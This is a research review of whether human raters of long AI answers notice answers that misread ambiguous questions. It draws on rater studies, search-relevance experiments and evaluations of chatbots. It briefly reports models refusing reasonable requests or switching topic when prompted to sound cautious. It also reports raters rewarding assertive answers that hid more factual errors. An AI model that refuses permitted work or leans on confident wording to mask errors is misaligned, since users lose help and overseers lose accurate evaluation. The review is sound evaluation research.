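All the explanations so far assume that the rater could find the mismatch by looking carefully. That may not be true when the question is ambiguous, because readers usually settle on one meaning of an ambiguous sentence, often without noticing another.

People can settle on one meaning of an ambiguous word very quickly, with no sense of having made a choice. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologist David Swinney had people listen to sentences containing words such as "bugs", which can mean insects or hidden microphones. Immediately after the word, both meanings were active in the listeners' minds, even when the context favoured one. A few syllables later, only the meaning that fitted the context was still active.

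Engineers who write software specifications face the same problem. Two programmers can read the same requirement, both find it clear, and build different things. Asking them whether the requirement is ambiguous may not reveal the problem, because each has only one meaning in mind. The crowdworkers who looked for alternative readings in AmbigQA had similar difficulty, even though they knew other readings might exist.

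Listeners can choose a reading without knowing it, and the choice can matter a great deal, as in the Bill Clinton interviews that Clayman also analyses. In 1992 an interviewer told Clinton that Gennifer Flowers had described a twelve-year affair with him. "That allegation is false," he replied. He could have been denying any affair, or only one that lasted twelve years. The interviewer noticed the ambiguity and pressed him, but Clinton still avoided a direct denial. Six years later he admitted to an affair with Flowers. In 1998, when another interviewer asked him to confirm that he had never had a sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky, he answered, "There is not a sexual relationship." A casual listener could take this as a denial that there had ever been one and have no reason to think further.

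The answer may even influence how the rater reads the question. Kamas and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment in which people answered questions, some of which contained a wrong name, and later had to supply the right name themselves. They gave the wrong name 13.8% of the time if they had seen it earlier, compared with 2.7% if they had seen the right one. In the debates, too, most of the people who misidentified the question thought it had been about health care, which was the subject of the answer. Similarly, a rater who sees "Hayao Miyazaki" under the student's question might assume the question is about the film and never consider the novel.

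### What would help a rater

| Explanation | What the rater does | Would a reminder to check help? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial matching | Compares the answer with the question too roughly | Somewhat, with more false alarms | People answering trivia questions |
| Presumption of relevance | Takes it for granted that the answer fits | Yes | News interviews and debate listeners |
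| Substitution | Scores an easier quality, such as the writing | Yes, if it asks about fit directly | Debate listeners rating speakers |
| Unnoticed disambiguation | Checks the answer against the wrong reading | No, unless it reveals the other reading | People hearing ambiguous words |

None of these experiments involved raters of AI answers, so every entry in the table is an extrapolation. Far more experiments support partial matching than any other explanation, but it may not be the main reason raters miss misreadings. The most important explanation probably depends on what the rater can see.

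If the rater has the full question about tranexamic acid, which mentions the tonsillectomy, a report about bleeding in the lungs conflicts with the question. A rater who misses the conflict has compared the two too roughly, trusted the report or been swayed by its quality, and a reminder to check could help. If the rater has only the shortened version, it contains nothing that conflicts with the report. The same is true of "Who wrote Howl's Moving Castle?" In these cases, unnoticed disambiguation is the most likely cause of the miss, and telling the rater to be more careful won't make them think of the novel.

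Pointing out the difference between the readings could help in both situations. In the Moses experiments, asking people what set Moses apart from Noah improved detection without adding false alarms, even though they already knew the story. A rater who has never thought of the novel would have more to gain from a note that the book and the film have different writers.

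## What do raters of long AI answers reward?

Studies of people who rate long AI answers partly support the common worry that raters reward fluent, confident writing and overlook whether an answer addresses the question. Confident wording makes raters miss factual errors, and raters favour answers that look complete and well organised. But they also mark down almost every answer that is plainly about something else. A misreading lies somewhere between a hidden factual error and an obvious change of subject, so these findings don't show how raters treat it. Two of the main studies date from 2023 and used models far weaker than today's, so the work from 2025 and 2026 is an important check on their results.

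### The reasons raters give

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, economics and law, to compare pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. In about half the pairs, Reddit users had written both answers. In the rest, one answer came from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. The experts picked the better answer and justified their choice in a paragraph, which took them 15 to 30 minutes per question.

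The researchers then analysed 50 of these justifications alongside 50 from crowdworkers who had judged answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web before answering. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. The experts chose an answer for its completeness 12 times and the crowdworkers 6 times. Both groups most often chose an answer because it was easy to understand. Crowdworkers were much more likely than experts to choose an answer for its conciseness or specific detail.

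These counts may make the crowdworkers look more superficial than they were. The two groups judged different questions, and the experts' form prompted them to comment on factual errors, irrelevant information and any part of the question that an answer had left out, while the crowdworkers could leave the comment box empty. Across the two collections, the experts' comments averaged 174 words and the crowdworkers' 46, so the experts could cover more in each comment. Raters can also report only the reasons they are aware of, and someone who trusted an answer because it sounded confident is unlikely to write that down.

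Some raters do notice when an answer addresses the wrong question. One question was about a person learning speech after getting a hearing implant. The rater found both answers coherent but rejected one as "completely irrelevant to the question since it is about a bionic ear". A bionic ear is a hearing implant, so that answer had the right subject but addressed the wrong question. A crowdworker praised a different answer for covering "two possible interpretations of the question", one about a word's definition and the other about an economic idea. Two such comments out of more than 500 are too few to show how often raters notice which reading of a question an answer addresses.

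Experts also disagreed about how much a fault should count. Two of them compared explanations of how a loudspeaker plays several frequencies at once. One rejected the explanation that used ocean waves, because sound waves vibrate in a different direction. The other preferred it because the image made the idea easier to understand.

Always picking the longer answer would have matched the experts' choices 68% of the time, while the experts matched each other about 80% of the time. Longer answers are often more complete, so this doesn't prove that length itself swayed the experts.

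### Which qualities predict a score

Since people may not know why they prefer an answer, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared the scores that texts received with the faults they contained. Crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten types of error:

- **Harmful:** unsafe or likely to cause offence.
- **Fluency:** mistakes in grammar or spelling.
- **Scope:** acting like a person, or offering to do things a chatbot can't do.
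- **Repetition:** repeating items or phrases.
- **Refusal:** declining a reasonable request.
- **Formatting:** ignoring instructions about format or length.
- **Relevance:** going off topic or including information irrelevant to the request.
- **Factuality:** stating something false.
- **Inconsistency:** misrepresenting or changing information from the request.
- **Contradiction:** conflicting with itself.

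A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The prompts asked for summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to instructions. Four models of the time wrote most of the texts, and people wrote the rest.

Hosking and colleagues then fitted a lasso regression to predict each text's score. It starts from a baseline and subtracts a fixed amount for each type of error in the text, setting that amount to zero for types that add little to the prediction. Six of the ten error types lowered the predicted score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less.

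The other four types were the rarest, each appearing in fewer than 1% of texts, so the regression can't show whether raters care about them. They included mistakes in grammar and spelling, which models made so rarely, even in 2023, that fluency in this narrow sense seldom distinguished one text from another. The small penalty for factual errors is also hard to interpret. Crowdworkers labeled the errors, and a second experiment by the same researchers showed that crowdworkers miss many factual ones, which the regression therefore couldn't link to low scores.

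The largest recent analysis found something similar. For *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury assembled 1.3 million human preferences between pairs of long answers. They scored the answers in a sample of about 5,000 pairs on nine criteria, using language models for some and simpler software for others. They then used the score differences to predict which answer people had preferred. Such a model gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the sum of the score differences (A's minus B's), each multiplied by its criterion's weight.

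| Criterion | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Logical organisation | 0.59 |
| Completeness | Whether the answer covers everything the question asks | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | Giving enough information without redundancy | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | Whether there is a concrete example | 0.12 |
| Fluency | How clearly the answer communicates | 0.09 |
| Factuality | Whether the claims are accurate | 0.05 |
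| Specificity | Precision and depth | 0.04 |
| Grammar | Correct, formal writing | −0.04 |
| Relevance | Whether the answer directly addresses the question | −0.31 |

At face value, one extra point for coherence multiplies the odds that people prefer an answer by 1.8, while an extra point for fluency multiplies them by only 1.1. An extra point for relevance cuts the odds by about a quarter.

People probably don't prefer less relevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that the two answers in a pair may often be equally relevant, or that wordy answers get high relevance scores but lose anyway. Overlap between criteria is another possible cause. Answers that address the question well also tend to be coherent and complete, so the weight on relevance can turn negative when the model also includes those qualities.

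A language model also produced the relevance scores. It had only the wording of each question, so it could give full marks to an answer that misread the question. The negative weight is therefore weak evidence of how people treat misreadings.

The preferences are of mixed quality. Many come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later but earned a higher score. The voters never had to compare the two. The dataset also includes the comparisons that Xu and colleagues released, so it is not fully independent of their study. All nine criteria together predicted only 68% of people's choices.

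A study that gave raters help with the facts found that accuracy matters far more. For *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment* (2025), Kamoda, Asai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge 1,200 answers to 300 Reddit questions. People wrote half of the answers, and ChatGPT wrote the other half in May 2023. The raters saw ten web pages from a Google search next to each question. They scored each answer for accuracy, amount of information, formality and overall acceptability, the last on a scale from 0 to 3.

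Predicted acceptability fell by about 2.0 points when an answer went from fully accurate to inaccurate, by 0.7 when it gave too much or too little information, and by 0.3 when it had the wrong level of formality. Raters do seem to care about facts when they can check them easily. But the same people gave all four scores, and a rater who likes an answer may score everything about it more generously. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores matched the error labels more closely when the same people provided both.

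Kamoda and colleagues didn't ask about relevance, and easier fact-checking would not expose an answer that is true on the wrong reading.

### Answers to an entirely different prompt

Hosking and colleagues also checked whether raters were paying attention by sometimes replacing one of the two texts in a pair with one the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored the replacement lower more than 97% of the time. The replacements presumably read as smoothly as the other texts, so these raters can't have been judging by style alone.

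But a text written for another prompt is much easier to catch than a misreading. If the prompt asks for a summary of an included news article, raters can see at a glance that a summary describes a different event. In the staged debates, a jump from terrorism to health care hurt the speaker's ratings but a jump from drugs to health care did not, which suggests that the distance between topics matters. Raters almost certainly catch fewer than 97% of answers that stay on the right subject but misread the question.

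The raters who checked for specific errors also marked the planted texts as false or self-contradictory more often than other texts, even though neither fault depends on the prompt and their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression of a text and let it influence every label. This makes it harder to count misreadings from error labels. A rater might think the Miyazaki answer is wrong for the student and tick "factually incorrect", although the statement is true of the film.

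### What confident wording hides

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the texts by putting an instruction in front of some of the prompts. The raters didn't see these instructions. One told the model to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Five models, including Meta's Llama 2, produced 1,500 texts. A separate group of raters confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended.

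A change of tone can also change how many real errors a text contains. To estimate the true rates, the researchers labelled 300 of the texts themselves. They left out refusals, which made up 3.5% of texts without an instruction and 24% of those with the cautious one. The table shows the share of texts with each type of error, first according to the crowdworkers and then the researchers.

| Tone | Factual errors | Inconsistency | Relevance errors |
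|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% / 12.5% | 8.5% / 14.6% | 14.6% / 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% / 20.3% | 5.0% / 15.2% | 6.3% / 10.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% / 24.6% | 2.6% / 19.3% | 3.9% / 5.3% |

By the researchers' count, assertive texts contained the most factual errors, yet crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. Crowdworkers reported errors at about a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive texts, compared with a little over half in cautious ones. Inconsistency followed the same pattern. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers was somewhat smaller for complex texts than for simple ones, so complex language did not hide errors in the way assertive language did.

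For relevance errors, the two groups' rates stayed fairly close whatever the tone, and Hosking and colleagues report no significant effect of assertiveness. This is the best evidence against the idea that confident wording hides every kind of fault, but it is weak because relevance errors were rare. Each tone had only about 60 of the 300 texts, so the researchers' 5.3% for assertive texts is roughly three texts. Only a very large effect would have shown up. The researchers also acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased.

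The tone instructions also changed the content of the answers. When a model called Command 52B was instructed to be cautious and asked how to make sloe gin, it replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin but could explain regular gin. When instructed to be assertive, it gave a recipe for sloe gin. The cautious reply explicitly switches to a different question, so the fault is easy to spot. That may be one reason crowdworkers and researchers agreed so well about relevance in the cautious texts.

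Whether confident wording hides a misreading from raters depends on which type of error the misreading most resembles. Suppose a student writes, "I have an essay due on the novel. Who wrote *Howl's Moving Castle*?" A rater would probably call a long discussion of the film irrelevant. If the answer is "Hayao Miyazaki wrote *Howl's Moving Castle*", it looks on topic but uses the title to mean the film instead of the novel. That is closer to inconsistency, because the answer has changed something in the request. A report about bleeding in the lungs has the same fault if the full question mentioned a tonsillectomy.

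This suggests that confident wording could help hide misreadings that keep the question's subject but change one of its terms. The comparison is loose, because most of the inconsistency in the experiment probably didn't come from misread questions. Two of the three kinds of prompt gave the model a text to work from, and a summary with the wrong figure would count as inconsistent. Checking a summary against an article is similar to checking an answer against a detailed question, but it doesn't require the rater to notice that a question has a second meaning.

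If the student writes only "Who wrote Howl's Moving Castle?", the Miyazaki answer fits neither definition, and a rater who thinks only of the film has no error to mark, whatever the answer's tone.

Even if tone does not affect whether raters notice a misreading, it may affect the score. Ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness and 0.53 with ratings of complexity, where 1 would be a perfect match. Hosking and colleagues point out that the cause could run either way, since a good answer may sound more assertive. The AI texts with the assertive instruction scored slightly higher than those without one. The cautious texts scored worst, though some of the penalty may have been for refusals, which were much more common among them. The debate listeners also marked down the halting speaker who gave a relevant answer.

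Raters who favour assertive answers could pass that preference on to the models they help train. Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose texts scored equally well. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, because the models also differed in other ways.

Newer work suggests that confidence still matters. In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), cited in *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), expressions of certainty such as "I am sure" increased people's trust in an answer. Longer explanations also increased trust, even when they were less accurate.

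### Misreadings that raters met by chance

None of these rating studies planted answers to a different reading of the question, so none measured how often raters notice misreadings in long answers. Oliveira and colleagues come closest, because the chatbots they tested misread several questions without being set up to. Three evaluators, all academics at a Portuguese university, judged answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. The 23 prompts covered public events, everyday problems and things that don't exist. Two analysts assessed the same answers separately and then looked for faults the evaluators had missed.

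One prompt asked about refunds for a delayed bus. Le Chat based its answer on the rules for flights and described refunds unrelated to delays. None of the evaluators reported this. Its effect on the score is unclear. According to one passage of the paper, the evaluators gave the answer full marks, but according to another, satisfaction was lower because the chatbot had not consulted the bus company's website.

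Another prompt came from someone who wanted to see Japan's cherry blossom but could only travel in mid-May. Le Chat recommended festivals that would already be over, and mentioned only at the end that the blossom has usually gone by then. All three evaluators rated the answer as relevant. No evaluator noticed when Gemini, answering a prompt about using AI in the classroom, assumed the teacher was Portuguese and then started discussing Beijing.

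The evaluators did object to some wrong assumptions. For the same classroom question, Le Chat assumed that the teacher was in the United States, and ChatGPT assumed Switzerland. The prompt hadn't named a country, so both answers addressed only one possible reading of it. The evaluators felt that Le Chat's answer was not meant for them, and they were considerably less satisfied with ChatGPT's. They minded less when DeepSeek also assumed a country.

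One prompt asked about changes to the "SNS", an ambiguous abbreviation because it refers to the national health service in both Portugal and Spain. DeepSeek's answer focused on Spain but mixed in material about Portugal and Australia. It scored poorly for satisfaction, but only one evaluator commented on the mixture of countries.

These cases suggest that people notice a misreading more easily when the whole answer is clearly meant for someone else. The evaluators lived in Portugal and could compare advice for Swiss teachers with their own situation. A passage about Beijing was easier to overlook in an answer that otherwise seemed to fit.

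According to Oliveira and colleagues, the evaluators often treated length and numerous references as signs of quality. DeepSeek's explanation of the April 2025 power cut in Spain and Portugal scored close to 5 out of 5, although 48 of its sources were missing. The evaluators also tended to see short answers as incomplete, and they valued extra information even when the prompt hadn't asked for it. An answer that misreads the question could benefit from both habits, because it can still be long and full of references.

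In the round that included the bus, classroom and health service questions, the form asked evaluators whether each answer showed an understanding of the prompt's intention and dealt with any ambiguities, so a lack of instructions is unlikely to explain the misses. But those were 2 of the 20 questions on the form, and the evaluators reported being overloaded. They also confused the criteria with one another.

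The study can't show how common such misses are, because it used three evaluators from the research team and had no count of all the misreadings. The analysts' judgement was also the only standard for what counted as a fault. The study does show that people who know they are looking for faults in AI answers can still accept an answer to a different question.

### When raters have to judge relevance itself

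Raters might notice that part of an answer is irrelevant without letting it affect their choice. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested how closely experts' preferences follow relevance. They used ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions that AI systems answer with long, cited reports. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each report four scores, including one for relevance, the share of paragraphs that directly address the question. The benchmark includes relevance because the systems appeared to stray off topic more often than they made things up.

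Five expert annotators, four of them with doctorates, ranked reports in sets of three by personal preference. Two annotators ranked each set, and the researchers split the rankings into pairs of reports. The experts' preferences matched the AI judge's relevance score in 34.5% of pairs. Random guessing would match roughly a third of the time, because each pair could end in a win for either report or a tie. When the researchers used only the pairs on which both experts agreed, the match rose only to 35.2%. The judge's overall score matched the experts' preferences in 51.6% of pairs, and the experts agreed with each other in 55.0%.

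The near-random match could mean that the experts gave relevance little weight, or that the AI judge measured it badly. To find out which, Hwang and colleagues had the experts tick every irrelevant passage before ranking the reports. Four experts did this for questions close to their field, and all five did it for questions they had written themselves.

| Compared with the AI judge's relevance score | Questions near the expert's field | Expert's own questions |
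|---|---|---|
| Expert's overall preference | 31.7% match | 22.7% match |
| Expert's own marking of irrelevant passages | 43.3% match | 54.7% match |

The AI judge evidently measured something the experts also recognised as relevance when they had to look for it. Yet the experts' overall preferences did not follow its score, even though they had just marked the irrelevant passages. The gap is clearest for the experts' own questions, where there was no doubt about what the asker meant.

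Hwang and colleagues attribute the rise from 43.3% to 54.7% to the experts' deeper knowledge of their own questions. But the two groups had only 60 and 75 pairs, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Rank correlation, a second measure of agreement, fell from 0.26 to 0.23.

Some experts' preferences lined up with their own relevance markings, so it would go too far to say that the experts ignored relevance. The weight they gave it varied from person to person. They also disagreed with the AI judge about what was relevant. When they reviewed 151 of these disagreements, often with access to the judge's reasons, they kept their own answer in only 15% to 17% of cases. In the rest, they either accepted the judge's answer or called the matter subjective. Experts were more likely to give way on questions that someone else had written.

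Most of these disagreements were about individual passages in a report, so they are better evidence about digressions than about misreadings. A report based entirely on a misreading of the question could get full marks for relevance because the AI judge sees only the question's wording, whereas an expert who wrote the question would recognize the mistake.

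## Can a rater know what the asker meant?

Even careful raters who see only "Who wrote Howl's Moving Castle?" have to guess whether the asker meant the novel or the film. Search companies have faced this problem for much longer than AI developers, because they pay people to judge results for queries that somebody else typed. Researchers in that field have therefore compared askers' judgments with outsiders'. Askers judge somewhat better, and their advantage was largest when the worse results came from a query with a word missing. But outsiders usually rank whole search systems in nearly the same order as askers do, so not knowing the intended reading affects the judgment of a single answer more than a comparison of systems.

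### Judging one's own queries

Chouldechova and Mease (2013) ran the largest comparison, in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*. They asked paid American assessors to pick queries from their own Google history that they had typed for personal reasons. This produced 23,530 queries, each with a known "owner". In six experiments on subsets of these queries, assessors saw a query above two sets of ten search results and chose the set they would prefer if they had issued the query, or said they had no preference. Each query went to its owner, without being labelled as theirs, and to five other assessors picked at random.

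To score the choices, the researchers needed pairs in which one set was better. They assumed that Google's ranking is, on average, better than any rearrangement of it. In each of the first five experiments, they spoiled the results in a different way. In the sixth, they compared two real versions of Google's algorithm.

An assessor scored +1 for choosing the better set, −1 for the worse one and 0 for no preference. For each query, Chouldechova and Mease subtracted the other assessors' average score from the owner's. They then calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average difference, which is the average plus or minus 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of queries. The average difference counts as statistically significant if the interval excludes zero.

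They also calculated that an evaluator would need roughly (1.96 × s/m)² judgements to be confident that one set was better, where m is now the assessors' average score and s is the standard deviation of their scores. Doubling the average score therefore cuts the number needed to a quarter.

| Experiment | Better results | Worse results | Owners needed | Others needed | Saving | Owners significantly different? |
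|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google's 1st, then 12th to 20th | Google's 1st, then 42nd to 50th | 19 | 24 | 21% | Yes |
| 2 | Google's top ten | Top ten with two high results and two low ones swapped | 191 | 322 | 41% | Yes |
| 3 | Google's top ten | Top ten with the 11th and 12th moved up to second and third place | 60 | 60 | 0% | No |
| 4 | Google's 1st, then 12th to 20th | The same, with the 21st inserted in fifth place | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% | No |
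| 5 | Google's top ten | Google's top ten for the query without its third word | 24 | 43 | 44% | Yes |
| 6 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | – | – | – | Yes |

The savings make the owners' advantage look bigger than it was for any single judgement. Across the first five experiments, the owners' average score was 0.003 to 0.049 higher than the others', on a scale from −1 to +1. Moving about five judgements in every hundred up one step, for example from no preference to the right choice, would produce the largest of these differences. Small differences in the average have a large effect on the number of judgements because the formula squares them.

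Chouldechova and Mease's Experiment 5 comes closest to testing a misreading. It used 4,870 queries of at least five words and produced the worse results by searching for an altered version of each query. For "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty", for example, the altered query was "Chase Freedom double warranty". Those results answer a slightly different question from the one the query's owner asked. This experiment showed the largest saving in raters, with 24 owners doing the work of 43 other people.

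The other assessors' errors also fit a misreading. In Experiment 1, owners and others chose the worse set about equally often, and the owners did better because they said "no preference" less. In Experiment 5, both groups said "no preference" about equally often, but the others more often chose the worse set, which contained results for a query that nobody had typed, so uncertainty alone does not explain their errors.

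The comparison has limits. The assessors could see the full query, including the word the search had left out, so a non-owner could in principle have spotted the mismatch. An ambiguous question contains no such clue, so the owner's advantage might be larger there. On the other hand, many of the missing words probably made little difference to the results.

Memory could also have helped the owners, who had searched for the same thing on Google before. Chouldechova and Mease built Experiment 1 so that neither set resembled the original results page, and owners still did better. Experiment 5 lacked this control, since the better set was Google's real top ten. Experiment 3 also used the real top ten, and owners had no advantage there. That counts against a large effect of memory, although the two sets in Experiment 3 looked more alike.

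### Why the ranking of systems hardly changes

An older, equally influential result seems to contradict this one. TREC is a series of search evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST. An assessor writes a topic, which describes what someone wants to find, and then judges which documents are relevant to it. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, had two more assessors judge documents for each topic and tested whether their judgements would change the ranking of the search systems.

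Two assessors agreed on only about 40% of the documents that at least one of them called relevant. Yet whether the judge had written the topic barely affected how the systems ranked. NIST gives the average Kendall's τ between the rankings as 0.938, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, so about 3% of all pairs of systems change places.

One possible explanation is that the TREC assessors knew what the author wanted because it was written in the topic. According to Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, the average TREC topic in Voorhees's study had a title of under three words, a description of about 20 words and a "narrative" of about 65 words, which spelled out what counted as relevant. The assessors in the Google study had only the query. But TREC's organisers had dropped the narrative for one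 of the two sets of topics Voorhees used, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Parry and colleagues also had eight academics who study search re-judge passages for 43 queries from Microsoft's Bing, without any description of what the user wanted. Two of them judged each query, and sometimes they could not tell what the user meant. "Dog day afternoon meaning" could be a question about the phrase or about the film of that name. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", a query about a speech disorder, one annotator imagined a patient's sibling who was worried about the future. The other imagined a reader with medical knowledge who wanted only the specific types, and rejected almost every passage. Their agreement on that query was close to chance.

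The ranking of the systems still changed little, with an average τ of 0.897, so about 5% of pairs swapped order. But some systems built on GPT-4o dropped significantly under the new judgements. The researchers also treated the new annotators as if they were search systems and scored their choices against the original judges'. The annotators reached about 0.81 out of 1, and the best real systems scored between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scores well above the annotators' ceiling may have learned one judge's idea of what the queries meant.

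Rankings stayed fairly stable without written descriptions, so averaging explains that stability better than the descriptions do. If a judge misunderstands one query in a way that favours system A and another in a way that favours system B, the errors largely cancel out over many queries. The Google study also fits this account. In each of its first five experiments, non-owners preferred the better set on average, as owners did, but it took more non-owners than owners to be sure of the result.

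Averaging ratings does not cancel errors that are all in the same direction. If one chatbot always answered the best-known reading of a question, and raters thought of that reading first, adding more raters would only make the chatbot's undeserved advantage look more certain. Experiment 6 may be an example of such a shared error. Non-owners judged the new version of Google's algorithm fairly negatively, whereas owners were neutral, as was the behaviour of real users. Google did not disclose the change, so nobody outside the company can check whether misunderstood queries explain the difference.

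*A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics* (Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues, 2016) offers clearer evidence that outsiders make the same errors. Twenty people at the University of Sheffield each described two searches from their own lives, including the context and what would count as a relevant page. The descriptions averaged 86 words. For 16 of the searches, the asker and five other participants judged the same 15 web pages.

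On average, an outsider agreed with the asker on 79% of the pages, compared with about half expected from guessing. A majority vote of the five outsiders also matched the asker on 79%. If the outsiders' mistakes had been independent, the vote would have matched about 93% of the time, but they tended to disagree with the asker about the same pages. They may all have lacked something the asker knew, even with a detailed description. Or the askers may have departed from their own descriptions, since some said in interviews that they were unsure whether to judge as themselves or by what they had written.

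The outsiders had some sense of when they were guessing. They rated their confidence at 5.7 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for the askers. The two groups were almost equally confident on a question asking which year the original Vienna State Opera was completed. On a question asking what led to the recession that began in 2008, the asker averaged 7.0 and the outsiders 4.6. Low confidence could therefore help identify questions whose meaning the rater had to guess, though it would miss questions for which the rater thought of only one reading.

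A rater who knows the subject can partly make up for not knowing what the asker meant. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared "gold" judges, who were subject experts and had written the topics, with "silver" judges, who were experts but hadn't written them, and "bronze" judges, who were neither experts nor topic writers. Agreement between the groups was low, and the choice of judge caused small but consistent changes in the systems' scores and ranks. According to Chouldechova and Mease, silver judges agreed with gold judges more than bronze judges did.

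That study's abstract exists in two versions, which differ on how much this matters. According to one, bronze judges may not be able to replace the experts. According to the other, on NIST's website, they may be able to, with some caution about how systems compare. In both versions, the preferred judges are the people who wrote the topics.

### Guessing the meaning from the results

A rater who doesn't know what a query means can look for clues in the results. In *The Effects of Choice in Routing Relevance Judgments*, Law, Bennett and Horvitz (2011) measured how often this changes a rater's mind about what the query means. Their 26 participants judged web pages for real search queries. Before seeing the pages, they wrote down up to three things the user might have wanted and marked the most likely. They could revise the list afterwards.

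Half of the participants picked each query from a choice of five, and the others had to judge the queries that someone in the first group had picked. Participants without a choice revised their list for 29% of the queries, compared with 15% for those with a choice, and revised their most likely meaning for 20%, compared with 14.5%. People tended to avoid queries they didn't understand. For example, none of the seven people who were offered "th50px500u" chose it.

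Law and colleagues treat revisions as a sign that the rater had not understood the query. A revision can be an improvement, because a rater who has never heard of a product can learn what it is from the results. But the results reflect only the search engine's interpretation of the query. If that interpretation is wrong, the rater will adopt it and judge the results relevant. The study has no record of what the original users wanted, so it can't show how often this happened. Most raters of AI answers are like the group that couldn't choose its queries, since they judge whatever question comes next.

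Asking raters to look for ambiguity does not solve the problem either, as a 2020 competition for question-answering systems showed. In *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021) describe how three raters judged each answer to questions that people had typed into Google. The raters first worked out what the question meant, searching the web if necessary, and then decided whether it was ambiguous. Finally, they marked the answer "definitely correct" if it was right on the usual reading, "possibly correct" if it could be right on some reading, or "definitely incorrect".

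Two raters agreed 86% of the time on whether an answer was definitely correct, but only 61% of the time on whether the question was ambiguous, which is not far above chance (a kappa of 0.23). The organisers counted a question as ambiguous if even one of the three raters thought so.

Raters who spotted an ambiguity still disagreed about which readings to accept. All three marked "who has the most superbowl rings" as ambiguous. The question could be about any person, only players, or teams. One system answered "Pittsburgh Steelers", which was right for teams. One rater called this definitely correct, another possibly correct and the third incorrect. Two raters called "Tom Brady", the right answer for players, definitely correct and none called it incorrect, although two coaches had more rings. The raters had to judge for themselves what the asker probably meant.

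The choice of which readings to accept can change a system's score considerably. Facebook's best system got 67% of the questions right if only "definitely correct" answers counted, and 80% if "possibly correct" ones did too. On a subset of questions that no rater had called ambiguous, the figures were 83% and 86%.

As in the search studies, the order of the systems was more robust. On the clearer questions, the systems in second and third place swapped, but less than one percentage point separated them either way, and the competition report describes the order as unchanged. The systems are long out of date, but better systems do not remove the difficulty, which lay with the questions and the raters.

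### Askers' ratings of AI assistants

In recent studies of AI assistants, outsiders' ratings also differ from users' ratings, although none of these studies separates misreadings from other complaints. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), annotators read and rated users' conversations with an assistant that guides people through recipes and home repairs. When the ratings were sorted into positive and negative, annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time (a kappa of 0.59) but with the users only 61% of the time (0.22).

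Agreement among raters is weak evidence that they understood what the user wanted. Evaluators often report agreement as a sign of quality, but raters who make the same wrong assumption about the user will also agree with each other.

The researchers attribute the gap to the annotators' stricter standards, which could explain much of it without any misunderstanding. The users' ratings also reflected more than the answers. A cook, for example, may give a high rating because dinner turned out well. People who completed their task gave an average rating of 4.17, while those who never started one gave 3.05.

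*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels of the emotions in people's posts with the writers' own labels. Agreement was poor, with kappas between 0 and 0.45, even though the outsiders could read the full posts, just as a rater can read the full question.

AI models that judge conversations have similar trouble. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 26 models could predict whether users of a Chinese AI assistant had clicked "like" or "dislike" on each answer. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the liked answers but only 62% of the disliked ones. The weakest, DeepSeek V3, recognised 12% of the disliked answers.

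Most of these misses probably have little to do with misreadings, because the most common fault in the disliked answers was excessive length. But one part of the experiment suggests that knowing more about the asker helps. The researchers tested several prompts on five of the models. Telling a model to reason step by step, or showing it examples, did not reliably help. Telling it to work out from the conversation what kind of person the user was before judging the answer raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points, but raters who see only the last question cannot use the conversation this way.

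### The limits of asking the asker

The obvious remedy is to have askers rate the answers to their own questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Americans with a health question of their own discussed it with two health chatbots. They rated two things that only the asker can judge with authority: how well each chatbot had understood their goal and how well it had tailored its answers to their situation.

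Askers are much less reliable judges of whether the advice was right, because a person who needs to ask a question often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. The study excluded health professionals, so its participants were unlikely to know the answer already.

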